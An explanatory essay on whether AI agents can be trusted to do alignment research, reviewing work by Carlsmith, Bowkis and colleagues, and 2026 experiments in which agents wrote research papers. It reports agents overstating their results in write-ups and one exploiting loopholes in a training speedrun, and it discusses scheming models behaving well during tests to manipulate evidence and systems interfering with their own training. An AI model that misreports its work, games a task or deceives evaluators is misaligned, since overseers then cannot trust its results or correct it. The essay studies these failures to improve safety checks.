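The invented water company would roll out a scheme with an 83% chance of working, because a failure would cost it only £10 million. If an AI system has an 83% chance of being safe, the odds of safety are 5 to 1, so releasing it makes sense only if a catastrophe would be less than five times as bad as a success would be good. At 99.9%, release could make sense even if a catastrophe would be up to about 1,000 times as bad. Someone who overlooked the shared assumption would therefore accept a far greater risk than they realised.

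Ten favourable results out of ten should also make people more suspicious of the theory. In this example, they raise the chance that it is false from 20% to 33%, because all ten are more likely to be favourable when the studies can't detect a problem.

An eleventh study of the original kind would raise the chance of safety by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so spending its budget on something different would be far more useful. One favourable study of the same strength that didn't depend on the theory would raise the chance from 83% to 91%. Testing the theory, and so reducing the chance that it is false from 20% to 5%, would raise the chance of safety to 95%.

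Nobody will know all the shared assumptions or be able to quantify them reliably. The agents may share training data, the reviewers may share biases, and the studies may share methods. A group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them seem to. One change can also undermine many papers. For example, if a new system learned to interfere with its own training, we could no longer rely on any study that had assumed this was impossible.

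Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of probabilities that show which conclusions depend on which assumptions. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Researchers would score the new studies by how well a separate agent could use them to predict the conclusions of all the original ones. People would then have fewer studies and connections to review, though the new studies could still rest on an assumption that all the originals shared. Debate and decomposition don't solve the problem either, because most existing versions rely on the answers to smaller questions being easy to combine.

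### Judging the process as well as the output

Carlsmith is more optimistic, partly because people rarely judge work by its content alone. Someone who can't follow string theory may still have good reason to trust a textbook on it, based on the authors' reputations and other physicists' reviews. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi because few people could invent one so good, but the same alibi from a superintelligence would prove very little.

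Carlsmith wants a comparable understanding of the AI systems that produce research. Researchers could study how a model behaves in a huge range of situations, looking for patterns that would predict its behaviour in new ones. They could also examine its internal workings for signs of what it is trying to do. This evidence could serve the same purpose for an AI system that Wentworth says an author's knowledge of their own reasoning serves for human work. But a scheming model could manipulate the evidence by behaving well throughout the tests, so Carlsmith considers detecting and preventing scheming especially important.

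His other proposal is to begin with the research that is easiest to check. He divides research into three kinds:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Whether a measurement improved | Reducing how often a model cheats on tests |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether a method can find a model's hidden objective |
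| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing about it | Identifying a danger that nobody can yet test for |

The categories depend on how people can check the work, not on how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it made predictions that astronomers could test, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research. He thinks people have a good record of judging normal science but a much weaker one in fields such as philosophy and futurism, where disagreements can last indefinitely.

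Much alignment research is normal science, and in some ways it is easier than biology. Researchers can repeat an experiment on a model within hours and inspect every part of the model while it runs. Carlsmith proposes automating this kind of research first, then using it to improve the checks on everything else. For example, researchers could withhold recent string theory results from an AI system's training, then see whether physicists from other fields, working with the system, arrive at the same results. They could also plant subtle flaws in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance enable people to find them.

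Carlsmith's first, relatively modest goal is to have AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts, while people may still check the work. He is cautiously optimistic that reaching it won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

Bowkis and colleagues would object that someone must judge how far even an experimental result applies, and Carlsmith accepts that any safety assessment is partly conceptual. Starting with testable research still seems right because it reduces how much people must take on trust. But someone must still judge whether results from the systems already tested also hold for the one about to be released.

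### Training on tasks that people can check

Developers might also train an agent on tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to tasks without them, which researchers call generalisation. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The training task is to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and developers can mark these predictions automatically. An agent that predicts the results well might have learned why models behave as they do, which would help it design better experiments.

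But the agent might only have learned to predict the test results. If the existing tests rate a carefully deceptive model as honest, the agent will learn to do the same, and developers won't be able to tell from its high score. They would then be relying on an agent trained to repeat the errors of the tests it was supposed to improve on.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that a model's ability to write well doesn't show that skill carries over to tasks that people judge badly. They are replying to people who cite this ability when they predict that training on more and more checkable tasks will eventually produce good judgement everywhere. Writing is fuzzy, they say, but it is easy to supervise, because readers can tell good prose from bad and developers can train on readers' opinions directly.

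Researchers can test whether training carries over to harder problems by using problems whose answers people can still check. If they can check answers at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, Carlsmith suggests training a model on level 1 and testing it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that a model trained on level 2 could also solve level 3 problems. The evidence is weaker if level 3 differs in kind, for instance because it is the first level at which the people checking can mistake a wrong answer for a right one.

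Bowkis and colleagues propose two further sources of known answers. Researchers could choose tasks that only experts can judge, then have non-experts supervise the agent and experts mark the results. They could also use research finished after the agent's training data ends. Testing weaker models with earlier cut-off dates would give researchers more finished projects to use, though the results may not apply to stronger models.

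To show with 95% confidence that an agent's conclusions are right more than 90% of the time, researchers would need 29 correct conclusions out of 29 test cases. The cases would also have to be independent and similar to the real task. Without a good theory of when skills carry over from one task to another, researchers can't be sure the cases are similar enough, so they still need a better way to check the real task directly.

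### What happened when agents did research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model no longer resemble the data it was designed for.

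The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. An author of each original paper then marked the agent's version as if reviewing it for the conference.

Both reviewers rejected the work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the runs, nine of 11 surveyed colleagues had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve.

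Their research judgement was much worse. They started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original authors, then dropped the best ones after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

One of these failures would be especially dangerous in safety research. The agent working on data detection tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Similarly, finding no sign of scheming is weak evidence that there is none unless the search would probably have detected it. An agent that gave up early could sincerely report that it found no sign.

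The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same problems as the human experts. But the reviewers listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would reject good ones. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting some early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

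*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) has a similar gap. Nobody compared its AI reviewers' verdicts with human decisions, so it is unclear how reliable those verdicts are. Agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. The reviewers rated the papers low for novelty and generality, and considered them favourable or borderline for a workshop but not good enough for a main conference.

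Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw nearly all the same failures. Still, the rejection of both papers is compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The papers' faults seem too basic for reviewer bias to explain both rejections, but the experiment doesn't establish how often agents would fail on other questions.

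*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that judged results by measurement instead of by a reviewer. Agents had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the agents had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

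The agents' write-ups overstated these results, which Owen and Bye reflect in their subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented data, and one reviewer complained that the writing was too heavily hedged. An agent can therefore report its experiments honestly and still draw a bad conclusion, or write confidently about a poor result. Epoch AI could recognise the exaggeration by comparing the agents' results with the human method's gain, but a safety assessment usually has no such figure.

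Agents do better when they only have to improve a number. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had them reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest to train an image classifier quickly. Fable 5 made real progress but also exploited loopholes in the task, and people had to regrade its solution. So even for research that Carlsmith would class as "number go up", someone needs to check how the agent got its result.

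### What this implies for newer models

Developers have since released more capable models, so these results don't establish what agents can do now. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), written for the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's test without fully solving it, but they already had information about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether models can invent such a method themselves.

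In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two leading models in the title, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. This suggests that newer models still have weaknesses in practical work, though these tasks differ from a week of original research.

Newer models will probably fix the most visible problems first, because clearer writing, full use of the budget and respect for a page limit are easy to check and therefore easy to train. This could make papers harder to review, even if they contain fewer errors. Poor writing now gives a busy reviewer an early reason for doubt. Without it, the reviewer will have to notice the leap from a few failed signals to "no signal works" in a paper that otherwise looks professional.

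Researchers should therefore repeat these tests with each new generation of models and measure the reviewers as well as the agents. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers. They could also give the AI reviewers the original human papers, unlabeled, alongside the agents' papers. A reviewer that rejected the human papers too would be of little use, even if it accurately described the faults in the agents' work.

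Researchers could test the agents more directly by training ten small models to pursue a hidden objective and ten similar ones not to, then asking the agents to write a safety assessment of each without telling them which is which. If the agents cleared four of the ten faulty models, their false-pass rate would be about 40%, too high to rely on their assessment of a system whose faults are unknown. If they cleared none, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. Planted objectives may also be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.
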